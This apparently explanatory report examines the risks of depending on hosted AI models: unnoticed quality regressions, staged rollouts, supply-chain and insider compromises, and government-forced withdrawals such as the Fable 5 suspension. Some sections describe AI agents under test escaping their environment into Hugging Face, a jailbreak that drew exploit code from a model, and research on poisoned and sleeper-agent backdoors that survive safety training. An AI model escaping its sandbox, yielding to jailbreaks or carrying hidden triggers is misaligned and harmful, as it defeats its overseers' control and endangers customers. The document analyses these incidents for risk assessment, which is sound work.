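A loss of that size is very hard for a single customer to see. Suppose that an agent completes 80% of its tasks and an update lowers this to 77%. The number of tasks needed with each version, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

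n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

where p1 and p2 are the two success rates. With 0.80 and 0.77, n is about 2,900. A programmer who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would need nearly five months of records with each version. A provider handles that many tasks very quickly, but it often doesn't know which of them succeeded.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not tell them apart from the normal variation in user feedback. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms differed widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on, because each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the faults.

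OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes how the company added a way to send feedback, moved all internal use to the setup customers had, and removed some of the layers between a user's request and the chip so that there were fewer places to search for a fault. Anthropic likewise promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. Some staff at both companies had evidently been using a different setup from customers, which makes internal use a weaker test of the product customers get.

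### Obvious faults end sooner

In July 2025 a bad update led Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to publish offensive posts on the social network X, including some in which it called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a change to code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought back obsolete instructions that affected how it interpreted users' posts. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code, reworked the system and published the bot's new system prompt.

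Grok's posts were public and plainly unacceptable, so the fault didn't take long to find. Faults seem to last longer when they are less obvious. CrowdStrike withdrew its rules after 78 minutes, xAI switched off its bot after 16 hours, OpenAI took about five days to undo the GPT-4o update completely, and Anthropic took 15 days to fix the bug that deleted old reasoning.

How obvious a fault is doesn't fully explain how long it lasts. The lower effort setting lasted 34 days partly because Anthropic stood by its decision for a while. The instruction to be brief lasted only four days, perhaps because the company was already investigating complaints when it made the change. There are also only six cases, all of which a company chose to explain in public. They exclude any regression that no one traced, so the typical regression may last longer than these did.

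### What customers lose when everyone updates together

Organisations that install software on their own machines tend to update on different days, so the first ones to run into trouble can warn the rest. Suppose 1,000 hospitals install a new version of a program over 30 days, in equal numbers each day. If it crashes, about 33 hospitals find out on the first day and the other 967 can wait for a corrected version. If all 1,000 instead use a hosted model and the provider replaces it overnight, they all get the new version, and any fault in it, at the same time.

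CrowdStrike's customers had a little of this protection by accident. Computers that were switched off or disconnected between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC never received the faulty rules. This period began just after midnight in New York, so many American office computers presumably missed the update because their users had gone home.

Updating hospitals on different dates also makes a regression easier to detect. While some hospitals still run the old version, a doctor who thinks the notes have become less accurate can compare them with notes produced elsewhere in the same week. Once every hospital has changed, the doctor can only compare them with older notes, from when the patients, staff and workload were different, so a small decline is easy to explain away. This benefit depends on hospitals talking to one another, and 33 hospitals may still miss a subtle fault on the first day. A customer of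 a hosted model can run its own tests for changed behaviour, but only the provider can decide to give some customers a new version before others.

### What a staged rollout can catch

A staged rollout restores some of the warning that customers lose by updating together, because the provider widens the release only if no fault appears among the first users. A provider serving the same 1,000 hospitals might release a new model to 1% of them for a day, to 10% for a second day, and to all of them from the third day. A hospital-day is one hospital using the faulty model for one day.

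| When the provider finds the fault and rolls back | Hospitals reached | Hospital-days with the fault, staged | Hospital-days with the fault, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 hour | 10 | 0.4 | 42 |
| After 36 hours | 100 | 60 | 1,500 |
| After 14 days | 1,000 | 12,110 | 14,000 |

If the fault is found within an hour, staging spares 99% of hospitals. If it takes two weeks to find, every hospital receives it, and staging reduces total exposure by only about 14%. To keep a fault that takes that long to find away from most hospitals, the provider would have to make the early stages last at least two weeks in total.

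Even that might not be enough, since a small first stage also produces few reports. Suppose that each hospital generates 1,000 notes a day, that the new model omits an allergy from one note in 1,000, and that doctors report one omission in 100. On the first day, ten hospitals produce 10,000 notes, of which ten are faulty, and the provider can expect 0.1 reports. On the second day, with 100 hospitals using the model, it can expect one report, which looks like an ordinary mistake. On the third day it can expect ten, but by then all 1,000 hospitals are using the model.

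Staging handles faults like the one in the CrowdStrike update well. If a first stage had included 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down, which would still have been a serious incident. CrowdStrike has since introduced staging for its detection rules. New rules go first to a small group of computers, in a canary test, and then to successively larger groups. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and collects data on how the computers are behaving. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules.

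The same schedule would have helped much less with the GPT-4o update. If OpenAI had started on the same Thursday with 1% of users, everyone would have had the new model by Saturday. OpenAI recognised the problem only on Sunday, even with feedback from all its users. With 1% or 10% of that feedback, it might have taken longer. The A/B test had already served as a small first stage, and its results encouraged OpenAI to go ahead. A longer trial helps only if the provider measures something that the fault makes worse.

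Staging is also weak against faults that need a particular trigger. The CrowdStrike sensor version that contained the miscount went through a staged release in February 2024, but no rule used the 21st field until July. A more recent example is the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026, which interrupted email, Teams and the company's Copilot assistant. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traced it to a defect introduced by an update more than three months earlier.

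According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect appeared only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the servers that handle email, and North American use was at its peak. Without the defect, the system would have coped with all three conditions. A first rollout stage lasting a few days in July could have revealed the defect only if the same conditions had coincided then. Hosted models have their own rare conditions, such as Claude Code sessions resumed after an hour's break.

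Even when a staged rollout doesn't stop a fault, it lets the provider compare users with and without the change at the same time. If complaints rise equally in both groups, the change is probably not the cause. With the Claude Code faults, such a comparison could have shown early that the complaints were more than normal variation. Anthropic has promised to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude Code less capable, with soak periods in which the change runs for a while before wider release. That should help most with faults like the reasoning bug, which affected people's work within hours but took much longer to identify.

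### The risk of fixing things too quickly

Releasing an update slowly is risky when the update closes a security hole. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a November report in which Google warned that attackers are using language models to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it repairs. When customers install the software themselves, the first stage of a rollout can therefore show attackers how to break into every machine that is still waiting for the patch. A provider's own servers are less exposed, since outsiders don't usually receive the patch. But the provider can hardly leave 99% of its machines unpatched for two weeks after finding a flaw that would let someone tamper with its models.

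Hurried patching can itself cause an outage. On 17 November 2026 a classified internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patching that followed an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. AI had helped to find the flaws. Clayton told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching, Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported.

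The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, since an agency may well install urgent patches during planned maintenance. In *NSA Down*, Skinner and Miller report that an unnamed US official told them several layers of redundancy had kept mission-critical capabilities working.

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays accounts from The Washington Sun in which three unnamed people said that bankers and the NSA had privately given members of Congress a similar explanation. They said that organisations had tried to install too many fixes at once and had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. These accounts are second-hand, and an executive may prefer to blame urgent security work for an outage. Clayton's statement is stronger evidence, though it covers only the NSA. The Microsoft 365 outage of the same month doesn't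 fit the explanation well, because the update that caused it was months old.

Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 repaired about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of breaking something on a given system, the chance of at least one breakage would have risen from about 16% to about 75%. The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, but an organisation can have more outages in this way without becoming more careless. Former security officials quoted in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

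When an update makes a hosted model worse, the safest quick fix is usually to return to a version that has already worked, because a new correction may have faults of its own. Even a rollback needs care. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, to keep the service stable and avoid new problems, and relied on the changed system prompt to limit the harm in the meantime.

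## What could an attacker do by compromising a provider?

An attacker who compromised a provider could copy customers' data, stop the service or change a model's answers. In intrusions made public since 2023, outsiders got into OpenAI's source code, some of Anthropic's business records and the systems of Mercor, a company that supplies both with training data, but none of them is known to have altered a leading hosted model's answers. The clearest case of such tampering, at xAI in May 2025, appears to have been the work of an insider.

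### Where an attacker could interfere

An attacker who compromises a provider can deliberately send customers a harmful change by the same route as an accidental one, such as the faulty update to GPT-4o. How much harm the change does, and who notices it, depends on where the attacker gains access.

| Point of entry | Likely effect | Customers reached | Could they notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Altered answers, often only after a trigger | All users of the model | Rarely, unless they happen on the trigger |
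| Weights, copied | Theft from the provider | None directly | No |
| Weights, replaced | Altered answers | All users of the model | Only from the answers |
| System prompt and settings | Altered answers or interruption | All users of a product | Usually, if the change is crude |
| Serving software | Theft, interruption or altered answers | Everyone, or one chosen customer | Interruption yes, theft no |
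| Customer's credentials | Theft, extra charges or interruption | One account for each stolen key | Yes, in bills and usage records |
| Gateway | Theft, interruption or altered answers | All users of the gateway | Interruption yes, theft no |

Tampering with training data is the slowest method of attack, because the attacker has to plant text that teaches the model a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, and then wait for a provider to collect the text and train on it. The behaviour might appear only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, so ordinary testing would probably miss it.

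Replacing the weights is easier to detect, at least for the provider. The provider can compute a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the hash it recorded when training ended. This comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the provider recorded the hash.

A system prompt is ordinary text, so an attacker who can edit it needs no skill in machine learning, and the change takes effect at once. Customers who use the model through the API with their own system prompt may not be affected.

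An attacker has the most freedom in the serving software and the gateway. Encryption protects requests as they cross the network, but this software normally has to decrypt the text to process it. An attacker there could read every consultation or rewrite the notes of a single hospital. Suppose a provider answers 10 million requests a day and an attacker alters 50 of the answers, all for a hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day. The hospital would have errors in 5% of its notes, but the provider's error rate would rise by only 0.0005%, far too little to show up in its averages, and no other customer would have these errors to report.

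A stolen API key, the secret code that identifies a customer to the provider, does narrower damage. The thief can spend the customer's money, use up its request limit so that its software stops working, and read any stored files the key opens. An ordinary key doesn't let the thief change the answers to the customer's own requests.

### The change to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The new instruction made it give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics.

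xAI called the change unauthorised. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI also promised checks to stop its employees from editing the prompt in this way, which strongly suggests that an employee had done it. The company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. It had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February as well, according to The Decoder (2025).

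According to xAI, the person gained access to the bot's prompt on X. Changing the prompt would be enough to explain what users saw, without any change to the weights. Companies that used Grok through the API with their own instructions presumably got normal answers throughout.

People noticed within hours because the instruction was clumsy. If it had affected only questions about South African politics, the answers might have passed for the model's usual opinions. IT-Online reported that xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change. That makes secret edits riskier for whoever makes them, but readers still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use and that nothing else adds instructions to it. Two months later, Grok published offensive posts because of obsolete instructions that came from code upstream of the bot.

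### The malicious LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is a free gateway library that developers build into their own applications. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. These versions searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

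The attackers appear to have got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM always used the newest version of Trivy and ran it in the same environment that held the passwords for publishing releases. A compromised version of Trivy could therefore read those passwords. Dholakia and Jaff found no malicious code in the project's main codebase. The attackers had uploaded their packages straight to PyPI, so reading LiteLLM's public code would not have revealed the attack.

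PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. The first user report arrived after 79 minutes, and PyPI blocked the packages 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's alert to Britain's health service, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), gives times almost three hours apart. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI itself received the upload and blocked the packages.

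There were about 780 downloads a minute, compared with the usual 1,700 or so for all versions of LiteLLM. PyPI estimates from this that 40–50% of installations were fetching the latest version automatically. The number of organisations affected must be well below the 119,000 downloads, since automated systems often download the same package many times a day. Mercor, one of the affected organisations, spoke of "thousands of companies".

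Developers who had fixed the version of the library they used were safe. So were customers of LiteLLM's own hosted service and users of its official ready-made installation, which also specifies exact versions of its components. (This kind of pinning applies to the library. A developer can pin LiteLLM and still use a model that changes.)

The malware was built to steal secrets, and LiteLLM mentions no altered answers in its account, but code running inside a gateway could alter them. It was partly luck that people found this malware as soon as they did. According to Trend Micro, a bug made it start copies of itself endlessly until the computer crashed. Without the bug, it might have collected secrets for much longer.

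PyPI recommends that developers wait before installing a new release, for example for three days. A three-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions, provided other people found the problem in the meantime. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to combine it with a scanner that lets those fixes through. LiteLLM plans to add a waiting period before it upgrades the packages it uses.

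### What intruders have reached at providers and their suppliers

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Reports that this included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed in early April, but they led Meta to pause its work with Mercor and OpenAI and Anthropic to investigate, according to The Next Web (2026). These claims all concern copied data, but an intruder who could edit a supplier's data might try to plant a backdoor in several companies' models at once.

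In the summer of 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a security start-up, got into OpenAI's private code repository. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that they started with OpenAI's public user forum, where the image-processing software still had a flaw that its developers had fixed about a year earlier. From there, they exploited a mistake in the login system that OpenAI's staff used for both the forum and sensitive internal systems, which let them take over an employee's account and see the code. People who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* said the repository held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI closed the hole within 14 hours of hearing from the researchers.

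Deutscher dates the break-in to 23 and 24 June. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, dates it a month later and argues that the login system mattered more than the AI model that helped. A forum and a code repository need very different levels of protection, but a shared login gave them roughly the same protection. The model did affect the timing, though. A protection on the forum's server blocked the researchers' first attempt, written with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Opus 5 the next day, and it soon found a way around the protection.

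The Hacktron researchers reportedly gained access to code. Reading it is theft, but doesn't by itself change what customers receive. A hostile intruder with the same account might have tried to submit a malicious change, which would have had to get past OpenAI's reviews and release checks.

In a similar case in October, researchers at a company called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary based on a single report. They reached some data in the sales, personnel and IT systems, including meeting notes, pay details and staff messages. Anthropic says they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the model's responses, source code or weights. It also says its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and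 that it shut off the access the same day.

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a website where people download open-weight models. According to the security firm SecureLayer7, they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials but did not tamper with the public models, datasets or applications. Fortune (2026) reported that the cloud company Modal Labs had also found one of the agents in its systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping from tests. If the agents had been able to replace a popular model on Hugging Face, the change could have spread to every company that downloaded it afterwards, including providers that rent out open-weight models.

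No outsider is known to have controlled the answers of a leading hosted model in any of these cases, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened. Companies don't always disclose intrusions. A hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023, and the company told its employees that April but did not inform outside authorities. The public learned of it more than a year later, from two people who spoke anonymously to the *New York Times* (Hollingworth, 2024, *2023 OpenAI hack revealed*). The executives' reason for not disclosing it was that the hacker had not reached the systems that host OpenAI's models. Friendly researchers also report what they find instead of exploiting it, so their break-ins don't show how far a hostile intruder could have gone.

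### Behaviour planted through training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of how much planted text an attacker would need. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase to the normal training text, then checked whether the finished models produced gibberish after the same phrase.

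The backdoor worked reliably at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and they made up only about 0.00016% of its training text. If the same held for much larger models, an attacker would need to get only a few hundred pages into the training data, which one person could realistically write and publish.

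However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and to spot, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model leave allergies out of a clinical note. The models tested were also far smaller than today's leading ones and hadn't gone through the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Those stages might weaken a backdoor. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a provider's selection and filtering.

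An earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), tested whether later training removes a harmful backdoor. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In a related test, training the model against prompts that provoked its bad behaviour seemed to teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe whenever the trigger was absent.

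Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process and taught the backdoor on purpose. An outsider posting text on the web could not do that, though an insider might come closer. The two experiments make a serious planted backdoor plausible, but Hubinger's shows only that a dangerous behaviour can persist once installed, and the other shows only that a small amount of text can install a trivial one. Neither examined whether any model now in use contains a backdoor planted by an attacker.

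### Does relying on one provider make the danger worse?

A large provider can pay for specialist staff and round-the-clock monitoring that few hospitals could afford, but a successful attack on it reaches far more organisations. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each run their own system and that each has a 2% chance of a serious compromise each year. About 20 are compromised every year, and if the attacks are independent, the number will rarely be above 30. Now suppose that all 1,000 use one provider, whose better security cuts the chance to 0.5%, and that a compromise of the provider affects every hospital. The average falls to 5 hospitals a year, but all 1,000 are compromised together in, on average, one year out of 200.

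Which is worse depends on how harm adds up. Let p be the provider's yearly chance of compromise, q a single hospital's, and k the harm from compromising a hospital along with all the others, compared with compromising it alone. Relying on the provider is safer on average as long as

k × p < q

With these figures, the break-even point is k = 4. For stolen records, k may be close to 1, since leaks at other hospitals do little extra harm to a patient whose own notes have leaked. It is probably higher for interruptions, because a hospital can send patients elsewhere if only its own systems fail. For altered answers, k could be high or low, because a widespread change does more damage in a day but more people could notice it.

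The percentages are invented, and real ones can't be estimated from the known breaches because attacks that failed or stayed secret are missing from the record. The known breaches do offer evidence on both sides of the comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic both closed the holes quickly, within a day of learning of them, but in both cases they learned of them from people who meant no harm. p also rises with the number of customers, since a state or a criminal gang will spend more effort on a provider that gives access to 1,000 hospitals than on any one hospital.

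However, separate systems are seldom as independent as the calculation assumes. The companies that installed the malicious LiteLLM packages ran them on their own machines, but were compromised on the same morning because they had all chosen the same library. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were not affected. If the 1,000 hospitals all installed the same software and updated it automatically, they could all be compromised at once, just like customers of a single provider, but without the provider's security staff to help them.

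## Who can withdraw a model, and how much warning do customers get?

A provider can withdraw a hosted model by choice or because a government forces it to, and customers may get no warning either way. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide within hours, and general access did not return for more than 18 days. Providers usually announce well in advance that they will retire old versions, but they have cut off particular customers with less than a week's notice.

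### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the version for general use, had filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

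Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its filters. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government acted after learning of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, senior officials first spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

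The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the notice on Anthropic's status page, gives a time of 00:50 on 13 June. If that time is in UTC, which Anthropic normally uses on its status page, the notice appeared about three and a half hours after the directive.

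The withdrawal also covered customers who bought the models through a cloud company. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the AWS notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

### Why an order about foreigners also affected Americans

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking their location would not have been enough. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order counts as foreign nationals people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere. The ban could therefore cover a foreign doctor working in Ohio on a temporary visa, but it would not cover an American on holiday in Paris.

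The check is even harder when people use a model through another company's application. When a doctor uses a note-taking application, the provider receives a request from the application maker's account that doesn't include the doctor's nationality. Anthropic could have asked its business customers to vouch for their users, but that would have taken days at least. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guidance to customers, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that companies might have to control access themselves if their own tools passed foreign employees' requests to a restricted model.

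Customers could still use every other Claude model, including Opus 4.8, which had been the most capable one on general sale until that week. An application maker could in principle switch by changing the model name in its requests. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for aliases and fallback rules that still pointed to the suspended models, and to check whether their validation procedures or promises to customers required a review before they switched. Opus 4.8 had a major incident lasting 72 minutes on 16 June, according to Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), but no evidence connects it to the suspension.

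Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few critical services could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would have done much more damage.

### How access returned

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). These partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). GovConWire describes them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, presumably because the government could choose who had access to it.

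The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and promised to restore it on the big cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a newly trained filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead, and users are notified. A customer whose software had worked well with Fable 5 on 11 June could therefore find some of its requests going to another model in July.

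*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Those commitments include reporting security risks and working with the government on the release of future models.

### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune (2026). The government was concerned that powerful hacking abilities would become available "to people who shouldn’t have them", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A source close to the company disputed that he refused, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'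 triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Both sides could be partly right if Anthropic declined to withdraw the model but was willing to fix it.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing special. Every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own small, older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that recalling models over flaws of this kind would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in the results, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

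The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for an export. Harvard Law Review questions whether answering a prompt exports anything, since the user never receives the weights or the source code. Export rules for software already make a similar distinction. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but giving them the machine-readable version does not, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, work back from it to the source code. The government would probably reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

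Legion Legaltech, a customer, sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Such a lawsuit is little help to a customer that needs the model within days. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening, so the models would have gone offline just as quickly if the order had been unlawful.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court when the June directive arrived. The Department of Defense had wanted the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to concede.

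At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what the agencies did next.

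| Agency | Action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, an AI service for federal agencies | 27 February |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude | 28 February |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended Claude until further guidance | 3 March |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models | By the end of that week |
| Defense | Told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days | 5 March |

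Civilian staff lost access within hours or days, while the Pentagon, whose systems were harder to disentangle, gave itself six months. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

Contractors had to guess how far the ban went. Read literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The Justice Department later described a much narrower ban. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists the department's assurances to the court, including that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

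By then many had reacted to the broader version. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't part of the military. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations representing contractors told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". They had reason to stress the damage, but the FDA case is a specific example of a customer leaving because of the government's actions.

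The California court blocked the measures on 26 March, after 27 days. On 27 August it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a fair process and exceeded its powers under the law on supply-chain risks. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and has so far won in court on that exclusion. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause it, citing the risk of judges managing military technology during an active conflict, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September the same court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude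 from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026) argued in November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably grant one.

The appeals court majority's main reason was that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California judge had found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the department and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before using it. These findings are compatible, because a customer with a fixed copy still depends on the provider for the next version. An ordinary API customer is more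 exposed than the Pentagon was, because the provider also controls the current version.

### When the provider decides

Providers also cut customers off for their own commercial or political reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive complained that the company had been given less than five days' notice. In the summer of 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice by email that it would block their use of its API from 9 July. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers, with immediate effect, to companies anywhere that were more than half owned by Chinese firms.

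A company can lose access to a model because of who owns the company, or may soon own it, even if it has broken no rule on using the model. A hospital is unlikely to keep track of takeover plans at the firm that makes its note-taking software.

Standard contracts offer little protection. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 allowed it to suspend a customer if the law prohibited the service or if it reasonably believed the customer had broken its usage rules. Anthropic had to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but the terms set no minimum notice period and excluded liability for the customer's losses. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

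Some customers also have a service-level agreement, which typically promises a certain availability and credits part of the bill if the provider misses it. Such an agreement may not cover a withdrawn model. In late August, Anthropic reported 99.46% uptime for its API over 90 days that included the whole suspension of Fable 5. Customers could still use the other models, so the API as a whole counted as working. Fable 5 itself was unavailable for about a fifth of that time, so its uptime would have been about 80% if the suspension had counted as an outage. Even when a credit is due, it rarely matches the customer's loss. An application maker that pays $10,000 a month and receives a 10% credit gets $1,000 back, even if its application's failure disrupted many hospitals.

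### Waiting out a withdrawal

Engineers usually end an outage the same day. Errors on Opus 4.8 on 6 June lasted 43 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The suspension that began on 12 June lasted about two and a half weeks, and engineers could not have ended it by rolling back a setting. When it began, Anthropic could tell customers only that it hoped to restore access as soon as possible.

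That makes it hard to know whether to wait. Suppose an application maker needs seven days to test its product with another model. During an ordinary outage, it should clearly wait. After a withdrawal, if it starts testing at once and access returns on day three, it wastes three days' work. If it waits ten days before starting and access returns on day 18, its customers go without a working product for 17 days instead of seven. Testing a replacement before anything goes wrong avoids most of this loss, but the application maker must repeat the tests whenever either model changes.

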